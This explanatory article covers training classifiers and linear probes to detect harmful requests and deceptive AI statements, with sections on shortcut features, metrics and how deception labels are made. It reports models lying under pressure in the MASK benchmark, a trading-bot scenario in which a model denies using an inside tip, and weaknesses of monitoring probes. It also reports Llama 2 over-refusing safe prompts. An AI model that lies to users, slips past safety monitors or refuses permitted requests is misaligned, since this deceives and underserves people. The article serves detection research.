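# Training classifiers to detect deception and harm from surface features

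## Classifiers, surface features and how they are scored

Safety classifiers are programs that identify text in a category of concern, such as harmful requests or deceptive statements. AI companies run them alongside their chatbots to block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and researchers build them to detect when a language model is lying. A classifier scores each input for membership in the category and flags the input when the score passes a threshold.

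A classifier for harmful requests must flag "How do I make a bomb?" and pass "How do I kill a Python process?", which a programmer asks when a program hangs. The classifier receives the words of the question, or numbers computed from them, but it should track what a person could do with the answer, which the words only hint at. Both questions begin with "How do I", and the harmless one contains the more violent verb.

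A surface feature is an observable property that occurs with a category in the training data but doesn't make something a member of that category. The word "kill", for example, is a surface feature of harmful requests. Formats, topics and writing styles can also be surface features. A shortcut is a surface feature that a classifier relies on because it was enough to classify the training examples. Shortcuts do little damage while new inputs resemble the training data, but they fail on inputs such as a harmless question about how to kill a Python process.

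*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts whose vocabulary resembles that of unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, it pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". The safe prompts include homonyms, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about historical events. The suite tests whether chat models refuse the prompts, but classifiers that rely on surface features can fail in the same way. Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

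### Three kinds of input

The simplest statistical classifiers count words. A naive Bayes classifier estimates from labelled examples how often each word occurs in harmful and in harmless text, then treats the words of a new text as independent pieces of evidence and adds them up:

score = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

The sum has one term for each word in the text. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, "kill" is twenty times as frequent in the harmful ones, "Python" is ten times as frequent in the harmless ones, and the other words are neutral. The Python question then scores log 20 − log 10, or about 3.0 − 2.3 = 0.7, and the classifier flags it because the score is above zero. "Python" lowers the total but cannot change what "kill" contributes. Counting pairs and triples of adjacent words helps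 where the same combination occurred in training. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) use such counts as a baseline, reasoning that a classifier that responds to meaning should clearly outperform one based on these counts.

A guard model is a language model that developers have either trained on labelled examples or instructed to classify text against a safety policy. Its input is the whole text, including the word order. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested the instructed kind. They appended each request to a fixed detection prompt, ran one of Google's Gemini models on the result and converted the reply into a decision. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained models of several sizes to complete a closing question with "harmful" or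 "not". The probability of the word "harmful" can then serve as the score. The training set held about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons. A guard model can account for how "Python" changes the meaning of "kill", but it is expensive to run. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about a quarter.

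A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it reads or writes text. The model stays fixed during this training. Because the monitored model produces its activations anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues found that their better linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe more elaborate than a linear one. It had a weighted error rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for an instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

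Word-based methods came first. Keyword filters block any text that contains a listed word. Spam filters of the early 2000s instead learned word weights from examples, using methods such as naive Bayes. Researchers later trained classifiers on text that people had labelled as toxic or hateful, and by 2021 Röttger and others had written test suites for hate speech detectors, which became a model for *XSTest*. Linear probes began separately, with Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on the layers of neural networks. Researchers brought the two approaches together once chatbots could give dangerous instructions. In 2025 Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models trained on synthetic data based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor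 that screens all traffic with a linear probe, passes suspicious exchanges to a combined guard model and probe, and flags 0.05% of traffic. Google uses probes to detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Work on deception has moved more slowly towards deployment. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts to train probes for false statements and compared the probes with language models that monitor text.

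### The linear probe

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has its own activation h, a list of numbers; in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The developer chooses a layer and records the activations there. The probe consists of a list of weights w, one for each entry of h, and a constant b. Its score is

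s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where d is the length of the list. In geometric terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and s grows as h moves along it. The logistic function converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

For training, every example carries a label y, which is 1 for members of the category and 0 for the rest. The logistic loss, also known as binary cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes:

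loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

On a harmful example, the loss is 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the total loss over all examples. Each example changes w in proportion to (y − p)h, so a harmful example that scored too low adds some of its activation to w, and a harmless example that scored too high subtracts some. Harm enters this rule only through the labels, so any direction that separates the two groups lowers the loss, including one that corresponds to layout or vocabulary.

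A text has many tokens and usually only one label, so developers must decide which activations to use. Wang and colleagues take the last token, whose activation can draw on everything before it. Another common choice is to average over all n tokens:

s = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ + b

Averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so training needs only one list of numbers per text. However, averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long text. If b is zero and a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 adjacent harmful tokens that score +10 and 980 others that score −1, the mean is −0.78 and the text passes. An alternative is to keep a moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, and to score the text by the highest value reached. In this example, the moving average rises above 9 by the fourth token of the harmful passage.

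The remedy also produces more false positives. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, mostly program code. The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks inserted in the long prompts, while the moving-average version missed under 2%. But the moving-average version wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Taking a maximum over many tokens means that a harmless text has many chances to exceed the threshold.

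After training, the developer chooses a threshold τ on separate data, according to how much each kind of mistake matters. The classifier flags a text when p exceeds τ, which is the same as s exceeding log(τ / (1 − τ)). Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that look like attacks, and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. The large weight on ordinary traffic reflects a service in which nearly every user is innocent.

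### Surface features inside activations

A probe trained on a language model's activations can also rely on surface features. The activations carry the meaning of the text, but they also carry its format, topic and style, all of which help the model to predict the next word. When the training examples of one class share a format, the format may separate the classes more sharply than the meaning does.

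Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, demonstrates this on a related task, distinguishing prompts that test a model from prompts in ordinary use. Devbunova trained a linear probe on activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions, many of them multiple-choice, from the opening messages of real chatbot conversations, with the two sets matched for length. The probe classed 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the ordinary messages, but it had picked up the layout. When Devbunova used another language model to rewrite ordinary messages in benchmark format, without mentioning a test, the probe classed 94.5% of the results as tests. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone without changing the format had almost no effect.

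Devbunova trained a second probe on data in which both classes contained both formats. It classed only 7.2% of the reformatted messages as tests and correctly classed all of the test items in conversational form. The perfect score needs some caution because those conversational items, which Devbunova treats as an approximation, are opening lines from a single dialogue collection. The probe's training data included other lines from that collection, so it may have learned features specific to the collection. The model and the type of probe were unchanged, so the drop from 94.5% to 7.2% shows how much the result depended on the training examples.

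*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar control when writing the examples. Its probe comes from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share task, style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. This matching removes format as a cue, but a probe could still use the suggestive words themselves as a shortcut.

### Recall, false positives and AUROC

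Suppose a classifier scores nine requests. The four harmful ones (the positives) receive 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones (the negatives) receive 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The 0.7 might belong to the Python question.

Recall is the share of positives that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags three of the four positives and one of the five negatives, so recall is 75% and the false-positive rate is 20%. Moving the threshold trades one against the other:

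| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 = 50% | 0 of 5 = 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 = 75% | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 = 100% | 2 of 5 = 40% |

A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Accuracy is the share of all examples that the classifier gets right, which is 7 of 9 at the middle threshold. It changes with the proportion of positives in the test set, even if the classifier stays the same.

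AUROC summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half. The four positive and five negative requests form 20 pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five negatives, the one at 0.6 above four, and the one at 0.3 above three, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the pairwise chance, so it is also 0.85 here. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank negatives above positives. For example, subtracting every score from 1 would reverse the order and give 0.15.

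Deployed classifiers operate at the low-false-positive end of the ROC curve. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. A test set with five negatives cannot measure such a rate, because a single false positive makes the measured rate 20%. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand negatives would produce one false positive on average. AUROC also averages over high false-positive rates that no operator would accept, so in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues measure the area only between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

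### Where the test data come from

All these figures measure a classifier's performance on a particular set of examples. In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data, such as a fifth of the collection, which the developer held back from training. Out-of-distribution test data come from a different source or are of a different kind, such as the million-token prompts given to a probe trained on short ones. Transfer is performance on a kind of case absent from training, such as when a detector trained on lies about a document's contents is tested on lies about a model's own goals.

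On-policy text is written by the model being studied. Off-policy text is written by someone or something else, and researchers run it through the model to collect activations. A probe can use authorship as a shortcut. If the model wrote all the deceptive examples and people wrote all the honest ones, a probe could separate them by author without detecting deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore generated off-policy examples for the parts of their data set that contained on-policy ones. Most of the models they probed had written none of the training transcripts, so testing those probes on a model's own transcripts also tests whether they transfer from off-policy to on-policy text.

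## Categories whose members share no single feature

How well a classifier transfers to a new kind of case depends partly on what that kind shares with the training cases. A test for divisibility by two works on numbers nobody has written down, because all even numbers share the property it checks. Deceptive and harmful texts share no such property in their wording. Many everyday categories also lack a single shared feature, but people use them without trouble.

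### Games, weapons and vehicles

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asks readers to look at the things people call games and see whether they all have anything in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but patience has only one player. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different kinds, and ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has little else in common with either. Wittgenstein calls these overlapping similarities family resemblances, after the build, eye colour and gait that recur among relatives. He compares the concept of number, another of his examples, to a thread made of many fibres, none of which runs through its whole length.

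Wittgenstein says it is playing with words to claim that games share something because each has at least one feature from a long list. A classifier can check an example against such a list, but the list covers only the games used to write it.

Wittgenstein denies that "game" has a fixed boundary, although people can draw one for a particular purpose. They explain the word by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are games. In one example, someone asks him to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. The objection is fair even if the person hadn't thought of dice when asking. A developer who trains a classifier on examples faces the same risk, because the examples do not determine how the classifier will treat new cases.

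The philosopher Colin McGinn remarks in *Family Resemblance* that Wittgenstein introduces the idea of family resemblance rather casually and explains it very little. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, made it measurable. They chose 20 members, from obvious to doubtful, of each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing). The weapons ranged from guns and knives to poison, scissors, words, feet and screwdrivers. Four hundred psychology students listed attributes of the items. The students had 90 seconds per item, and 20 of them described each one. Four of the categories had one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. In three of those four, the common attribute also applied to many things outside the category. People eat every fruit, for example, but they also eat bread.

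Rosch and Mervis then gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of members that had it, and scored each item by summing its attributes' weights. An item with three attributes that occurred in 12, 8 and 3 members would score 23. The scores ranked the items in nearly the same order as other people's ratings of typicality, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. In a further experiment, typical members also belonged less strongly to other categories. Because these were correlations in categories people already knew, Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings in which they controlled the overlaps. Strings that overlapped more with the rest of their category were easier to learn and quicker to identify.

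Rosch and Mervis found that the five most typical weapons had nine attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included poison and screwdrivers, had none. For vehicles the figures were 36 and 2. Yet people who heard about the results generally insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even when they could not name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the typical members, which do have a lot in common. Similarly, a developer who collects the harmful requests that come to mind first will collect typical ones, and a classifier can score well on them by using features that less typical requests lack.

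Students in the experiment had a minute and a half to list features, so they may have missed a less obvious one that all members share. Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent such a feature. Bernard Suits tried to find one for games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. If he is right, games do share a feature, but it lies in the players' attitude to the rules, which a camera would not record. A category can therefore have a definition even if its members share no observable feature.

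H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, described a different problem at the edges of categories in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart calls this uncertainty open texture. It arises because people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Lawmakers who wanted a quiet park may never have weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars, so somebody has to make that choice when a toy car arrives. Similarly, when developers write a policy against harmful content, there may be no correct answer for a classifier to find for some new kinds of request until the developers decide on one.

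### Hidden facts and context

Lying has a fairly exact definition, but it depends on the speaker's beliefs and intentions, which are hidden. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the traditional definition, that to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, so he has lied, even though the man happens to be there. Someone who sincerely but wrongly reports that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied. A classifier that checked statements against the facts would get both cases wrong.

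In a family-resemblance category, every feature that matters may be visible, and the difficulty is finding a rule for combining them. Knowing more about what anyone is thinking would not help us decide whether a screwdriver is a weapon, for example.

In a relational category, the same words can belong or not belong depending on who says them, to whom and in what setting. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" lies if he wants the visitor to believe it. On the traditional definition, he does not lie if he expects the visitor to understand it as a polite way of saying that the moment is inconvenient. Similarly, a question to a chatbot about the lethal dose of a painkiller is routine from a nurse checking a prescription and alarming from a person who has just described wanting to die. A classifier may be able to tell the two apart from earlier messages in the conversation,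 but not from the question alone.

How a developer should fix a classifier's errors depends on the kind of category. If the deciding fact is hidden, the developer needs evidence from outside the wording, such as the speaker's other behaviour or a model's activations. For a family-resemblance category, the developer needs examples from more parts of the family. For a relational category, the classifier's input needs to include more of the context, and adding more examples without that context will not improve the classifier.

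### Lying and deceiving

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a lie, and the choice of definition affects what a lie detector should flag. Deceptionists hold that a liar must intend to deceive. Non-deceptionists reply with cases such as a witness who gives false testimony because he fears the defendant, but doesn't intend anyone to believe it. Some language model researchers also don't require an intent to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses work that counts a model as lying when it states something it believes to be false.

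If every untruthful statement counted as a lie, jokes, novels and actors' lines would count too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no contemporary philosopher defends the view that an untruthful statement is enough for a lie. Non-deceptionists add a further condition, such as that the speaker vouches for the truth of the statement, which depends on the setting. When one hardened negotiator tells another "That is the highest I can go", and both know that such claims are routine bluffs, neither treats the sentence as a guarantee. Lying is thus defined mainly by hidden features, but on these accounts it also depends partly on how the statement relates to its setting.

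Deceiving includes many things besides lying. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, in the extracts collected in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts such misleading truths as deception, along with actions that convey a false impression and the deliberate withholding of information that leads someone to a false conclusion. A true sentence, a gesture and a silence share no outward form. The deliberate cases share an aim, and Smith and colleagues use it to define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Strategic deception, like lying, is therefore defined in terms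 of hidden facts.

The word "deceptive" is also used much more loosely, as Smith and colleagues show with a scale adapted from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and cannot stop. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has previously got it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. All of these can produce false beliefs, but the processes behind them may have little in common. Smith and colleagues restrict their argument to the poker player's kind of deception because they expect ordinary testing and retraining to deal with many of the simpler kinds.

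### Accounts of harm

A typical policy on harmful content covers weapons, malware, threats and encouragement of self-harm. These topics share features with one another, but no single feature is common to all of them, as Rosch and Mervis found for kinds of weapon. Within each topic, whether a text is harmful often depends on its context.

Philosophers have several definitions of harm, which makes it hard to tie the topics together with a single one. On one widely held account, an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If a chatbot gives an attacker instructions that the attacker would have found in a library an hour later, the answer may have harmed nobody on this account, because the victims would have suffered the same injuries anyway. On a rival account, causing someone to be in a bad state, such as pain or injury, is harm whatever would have happened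 otherwise, so the same answer can be harmful. A third account compares people's condition before and after the act. It may not count a text that talks a patient out of a cure as harmful, since the patient may end up no sicker than at the start. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), argued that for the purposes of criminal law a harm must also wrong the person whose interests it sets back, so a sales plan that wins customers fairly from a competitor would not count as harm.

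The accounts disagree about particular cases, but in all of them harm depends on what happens to people after someone uses the text, not on the wording. A classifier for harmful content therefore has to predict consequences from whatever clues it receives.

Like lying, harmful intent depends on the purpose of the person asking. It can occur without harmful content, and harmful content can occur without it. A person planning an attack may ask for a train timetable, and a novelist may ask which poisons leave no trace. A classifier for harmful intent will therefore make systematic errors if a developer uses it to detect harmful content, and vice versa.

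### A worked example with four features

A small example shows what a classifier can and cannot get from overlapping features. Suppose it checks requests for the following four:

1. The request names a person.
2. It mentions a weapon.
3. It asks how to avoid notice.
4. It mentions somebody else's account.

Harmful requests come in three types that form a chain, with each type sharing one feature with the next. Type A, attacks on named people, has features 1 and 2. Type B, getting weapons past security, has features 2 and 3. Type C, breaking into accounts unnoticed, has features 3 and 4. Types A and C share none of these features, and benign requests have none of the four.

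Each request becomes a list x of ones and zeros, so that type A is (1,1,0,0). A linear classifier gives it the score s = w·x + b, just as a probe does with activations, and flags it if s is above zero. Many choices of w and b separate the training examples. A maximum-margin classifier chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. In the usual scaling, it finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every harmful example a score of at least +1 and every benign example at most −1.

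Suppose the developer trains the classifier on type A and benign requests only. A benign request scores b, because all its features are zero, so b can be no higher than −1. Type A scores w₁ + w₂ + b, so with b at −1 the first two weights must add up to at least 2. Splitting that total equally gives the smallest squares, and the result is w = (1,1,0,0) with b = −1. Features 3 and 4 receive no weight because they never occurred in training. The scores are

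A: 1 + 1 − 1 = 1

B: 0 + 1 − 1 = 0

C: 0 + 0 − 1 = −1

Type B lands exactly on the boundary, and type C gets the same score as a benign request.

Adding type C to the training data changes the weights to (1,1,1,1). Two more inputs help test this classifier. The first, transferring money out of somebody else's account, is a new harmful type with feature 4 and a fifth feature that never occurred in training. The second, a harmless short story about a smuggler who hides a pistol from customs officers, has features 2 and 3. The last column of the table gives the scores if the developer also adds the story to the training data as a benign example.

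| Input | Features | Trained on A | Trained on A and C | Trained on A and C, with the story as benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type B | 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Type C | 3, 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| New type | 4, 5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Short story | 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Benign request | none | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A classifier trained on types A and C catches type B without having seen an example of it, because it learned the weight for feature 2 from A and the weight for feature 3 from C. This interpolation between known types is the main benefit of a family structure. The new type reaches only the boundary, because feature 5 contributes nothing. A type with features 5 and 6 would score −1, like a benign request, because nothing in the training examples would raise its score.

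Interpolation itself is not guaranteed. The weights (2,0,0,2), with b still at −1, also score A and C at 1 and benign requests at −1, but they score type B at −1. They fit the training data as well as the weights (1,1,1,1) do, and only the preference for small weights favors (1,1,1,1). A learner that took the shortcut of relying on one sufficient feature for each type in the training data would miss type B.

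The short story has exactly the same features as type B, so any classifier that uses only these features, however elaborate, must give both the same score. Training on the story as a benign example stops the false alarm, but the weights become (2,0,0,2) and the classifier now misses type B. It also flags any request that mentions somebody else's account, because feature 4 alone scores 2 − 1 = 1. Fixing this requires another feature that differs between the story and the smuggling request, such as whether the text is fiction, rather than more examples.

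A clustering method based directly on Wittgenstein's idea has similar limits. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (Amanpour and Ghojogh, 2026) connects each data point to those of its nearest neighbours that pass a similarity threshold, and treats every connected chain as one family. On a toy data set of two spirals, a threshold of 0.60 recovers both spirals, but 0.70 breaks them into six clusters because of gaps between some of the points. In the four-feature example, a chain would connect A to C only if the data included B or something like it. The short story would work equally well as the link, because similarity alone does not distinguish a harmful neighbour from a harmless one.

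### Shared features inside a model

The four-feature example fixes the features in advance, whereas a language model computes new ones from the text. Deceptive texts that share no surface feature may therefore still share a feature in the model's activations. For example, the sentences "Paris lies in Italy", "Seven is even" and "Whales have gills" have no word or topic in common, but a model that has learned some geography, arithmetic and biology could detect that each conflicts with what it has learned and represent this along the same direction in its activations. Even the four-feature example allows a shared internal feature. A unit that activates when at least two of the features are present would activate for A, B and C. It would also activate for the short story, so a feature can be common to every member of a category without being specific to it.

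Smith and colleagues argue that a deception detector can generalise only if some consistent mechanism inside the model is at work whenever it deceives, at least at some level of description. The mechanism need not be part of the deception. For example, interrogators have some success because lying tends to make people nervous, although people can also lie calmly. In a language model, the most convenient feature would be one that has to be active whenever the model deceives, as a cause or as a by-product. A feature that separates true statements from false ones would also help, even if it responded in the same way to false statements that the model had only read.

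The mechanism might also be visible without access to a model's activations. Smith and colleagues report that the models of 2025 mostly wrote out their deceptive intentions while reasoning, and had difficulty carrying out complicated plans without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch the deception as long as complicated plans depend on it being written out.

To show that deception need not have a consistent mechanism, Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is only a huge lookup table with a stored reply for every input. Some replies would look like strategic deception to an observer, but the model would fetch them in the same way as all the others. A classifier trained on some of the deceptive entries could not predict which others were deceptive. A monitor that happened to have the right answers could still catch false replies by checking them against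 those answers, but not by detecting any sign of deception. Nobody could build such a table at full size, because storing every possible reply of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Their chess example is more realistic. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way to open a line of attack for another piece behind it. A chess program may play discovered attacks so often that opponents learn to expect them, yet contain nothing that represents a discovered attack. It searches possible sequences of moves and picks the one with the best result, which often includes a discovered attack. The moves have a recognisable pattern on the board, but the computation behind them has no corresponding component for a probe to find, so the inference from surface to internals fails in the other direction too. Smith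 and colleagues do not think that present language models work in quite this way. They add that a model that reasoned in its activations instead of in words might resemble such a search, though there is little evidence on such models so far.

The chess example is also relevant to what it means for a model to believe something. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. On this view, an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but is not necessary. A model could then count as lying when its behaviour is best explained by a belief that contradicts its words, even if no single direction in its activations encodes that belief. Philosophers who take beliefs to be internal representations would deny that such a model has the belief. On their view, a real lie always involves an internal representation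 that a detector could look for, though its form may differ for each subject.

Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. One of their examples is a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. This model probably reacts to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything, so a probe trained on its activations might learn to detect the name. A detector that recognised every strategic deception could also not flag the Alice model, which would be a failure only if the detector's developers had meant it to cover such reflexes.

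For a linear probe, the requirement has two parts. Some direction w and threshold τ must exist such that w·h exceeds τ for every kind of deceptive case, including kinds absent from training, and stays below τ for honest ones. Training must also find that direction rather than another that fits the same examples. The four-feature classifier trained on A and C shows that a suitable direction can exist without training finding it, since (1,1,1,1) and (2,0,0,2) give identical scores on every training example but classify type B differently. Experiments that measure directions for truth and deception in real models provide evidence about the first part. The second depends on which examples the developer includes and how accurate their labels are.

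## Deciding which examples count as deceptive or harmful

A classifier learns what counts as deceptive or harmful from its labels, so it also learns the mistakes in them. For example, if an annotator marks a harmless request as harmful, training adds some of the request's activation to a probe's weights instead of subtracting it.

Random labelling mistakes do limited damage. Suppose annotators flip 10% of labels regardless of content. A kind of request that is harmful 90% of the time is then labelled "harmful" 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a kind that is harmful 20% of the time is labelled "harmful" 26% of the time. The gap narrows but the order stays the same, so a classifier with enough data can still rank the two correctly. Systematic mistakes are worse because they correlate with a feature of the examples. If annotators label every role-play as deceptive, a probe that detects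 role-play will have a lower loss than one that detects deception, and more data labelled the same way will not correct the problem.

Wrong labels in the test set also distort measured performance. If 5 in every 1,000 requests labelled harmless are really harmful, a perfect classifier will flag those five and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard model, reviewed 1,420 apparent failures on its English-language benchmark. It attributed 731 of them (51.5%) to wrong labels and 648 to genuine errors, and called the other 41 controversial. The model's developers did the review and had an interest in the result. A review of failures also cannot find cases where the label and the model's prediction were wrong in the same way.

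### Comparing answers with and without pressure

An annotator who reads a false statement cannot tell from the text whether the model believed it. One solution is to ask the model about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the traditional definition of lying and treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie.

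Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a value to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which a false statement would serve some purpose. It might ask for a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. Ask the model about the same proposition three times without the pressure. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.
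3. Have another language model convert each reply into a value for the proposition. Phrases such as "some people say" do not count as giving a value.
4. Compare the values with a program.

The following invented answers about the poverty rate illustrate the possible outcomes:

| Answer under pressure | Neutral answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | Lie |
| 11.4% | 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | Honest |
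| Gives no figure | 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | Evasion |
| 5% | 5%, 5%, 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| 5% | 11.4%, 8%, 14% | No consistent belief |

A check against the facts would have classed the fourth row as a lie. Labels based on factual errors would also have made larger models look more honest, even though Ren and colleagues found the opposite. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60).

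The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs count as honest. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the same benchmark and gives honesty scores of about 45% for the model it describes and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Developers who want training labels need to remove the evasive and inconsistent cases, which are not clearly lies or clearly honest.

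Ren and colleagues checked their procedure by labelling 150 examples by hand, and the automated labels matched theirs in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its persona. Its replies agreed with the procedure's labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasions. This is useful evidence that the model could identify its statements as false, but a model that had only been playing a part would also answer that its lines were untrue.

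### Role-play, changed beliefs and reflexes

A contradiction between the two settings shows that the prompt changed what the model asserted, but not that the model meant to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues discuss three other explanations: the model may have treated the prompt as fiction, the prompt may have changed the model's beliefs, or the false statement may have been a reflex.

Ren and colleagues tried to keep obvious role-play out of their prompts, and avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe" because these make a prompt look like a test. They also left out claims of new evidence, which might change a model's beliefs. But they wrote the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check whether the model had that intent.

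Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt that casts it as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and wants to hide an incident. When the President asks whether the documents are secure, the model says they are, and it also describes itself snapping to attention with a face like a mask. MASK's procedure would label this reply dishonest because it contradicts the prompt. But the model might have been writing a story, in which case its character's false statement would not deceive the user.

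To test whether models find such scenarios believable, Smith and colleagues asked four Google models if they would expect to see the prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real applications. When asked who had most likely written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. The questions may have drawn attention to the artificial details, so the answers don't establish how plausible a model finds a prompt while responding to it.

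The same doubt applies to a scenario that several studies have used to test deception detectors. A model plays a trading bot called Alpha, receives an inside tip, and later has to tell its manager whether it used the tip. A denial is a lie if the model believes the manager is real, but if it reads the scenario as an instruction to play a dishonest trader, it may be cooperating with the user who wrote the scenario.

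A model can also say something false because of a formatting instruction. In an early version of another benchmark, which its authors have since toned down, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a deliberate attempt to mislead the user, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably combining a refusal with the required format, although they allow that it may have been trying to deceive the user and failed to conceal this.

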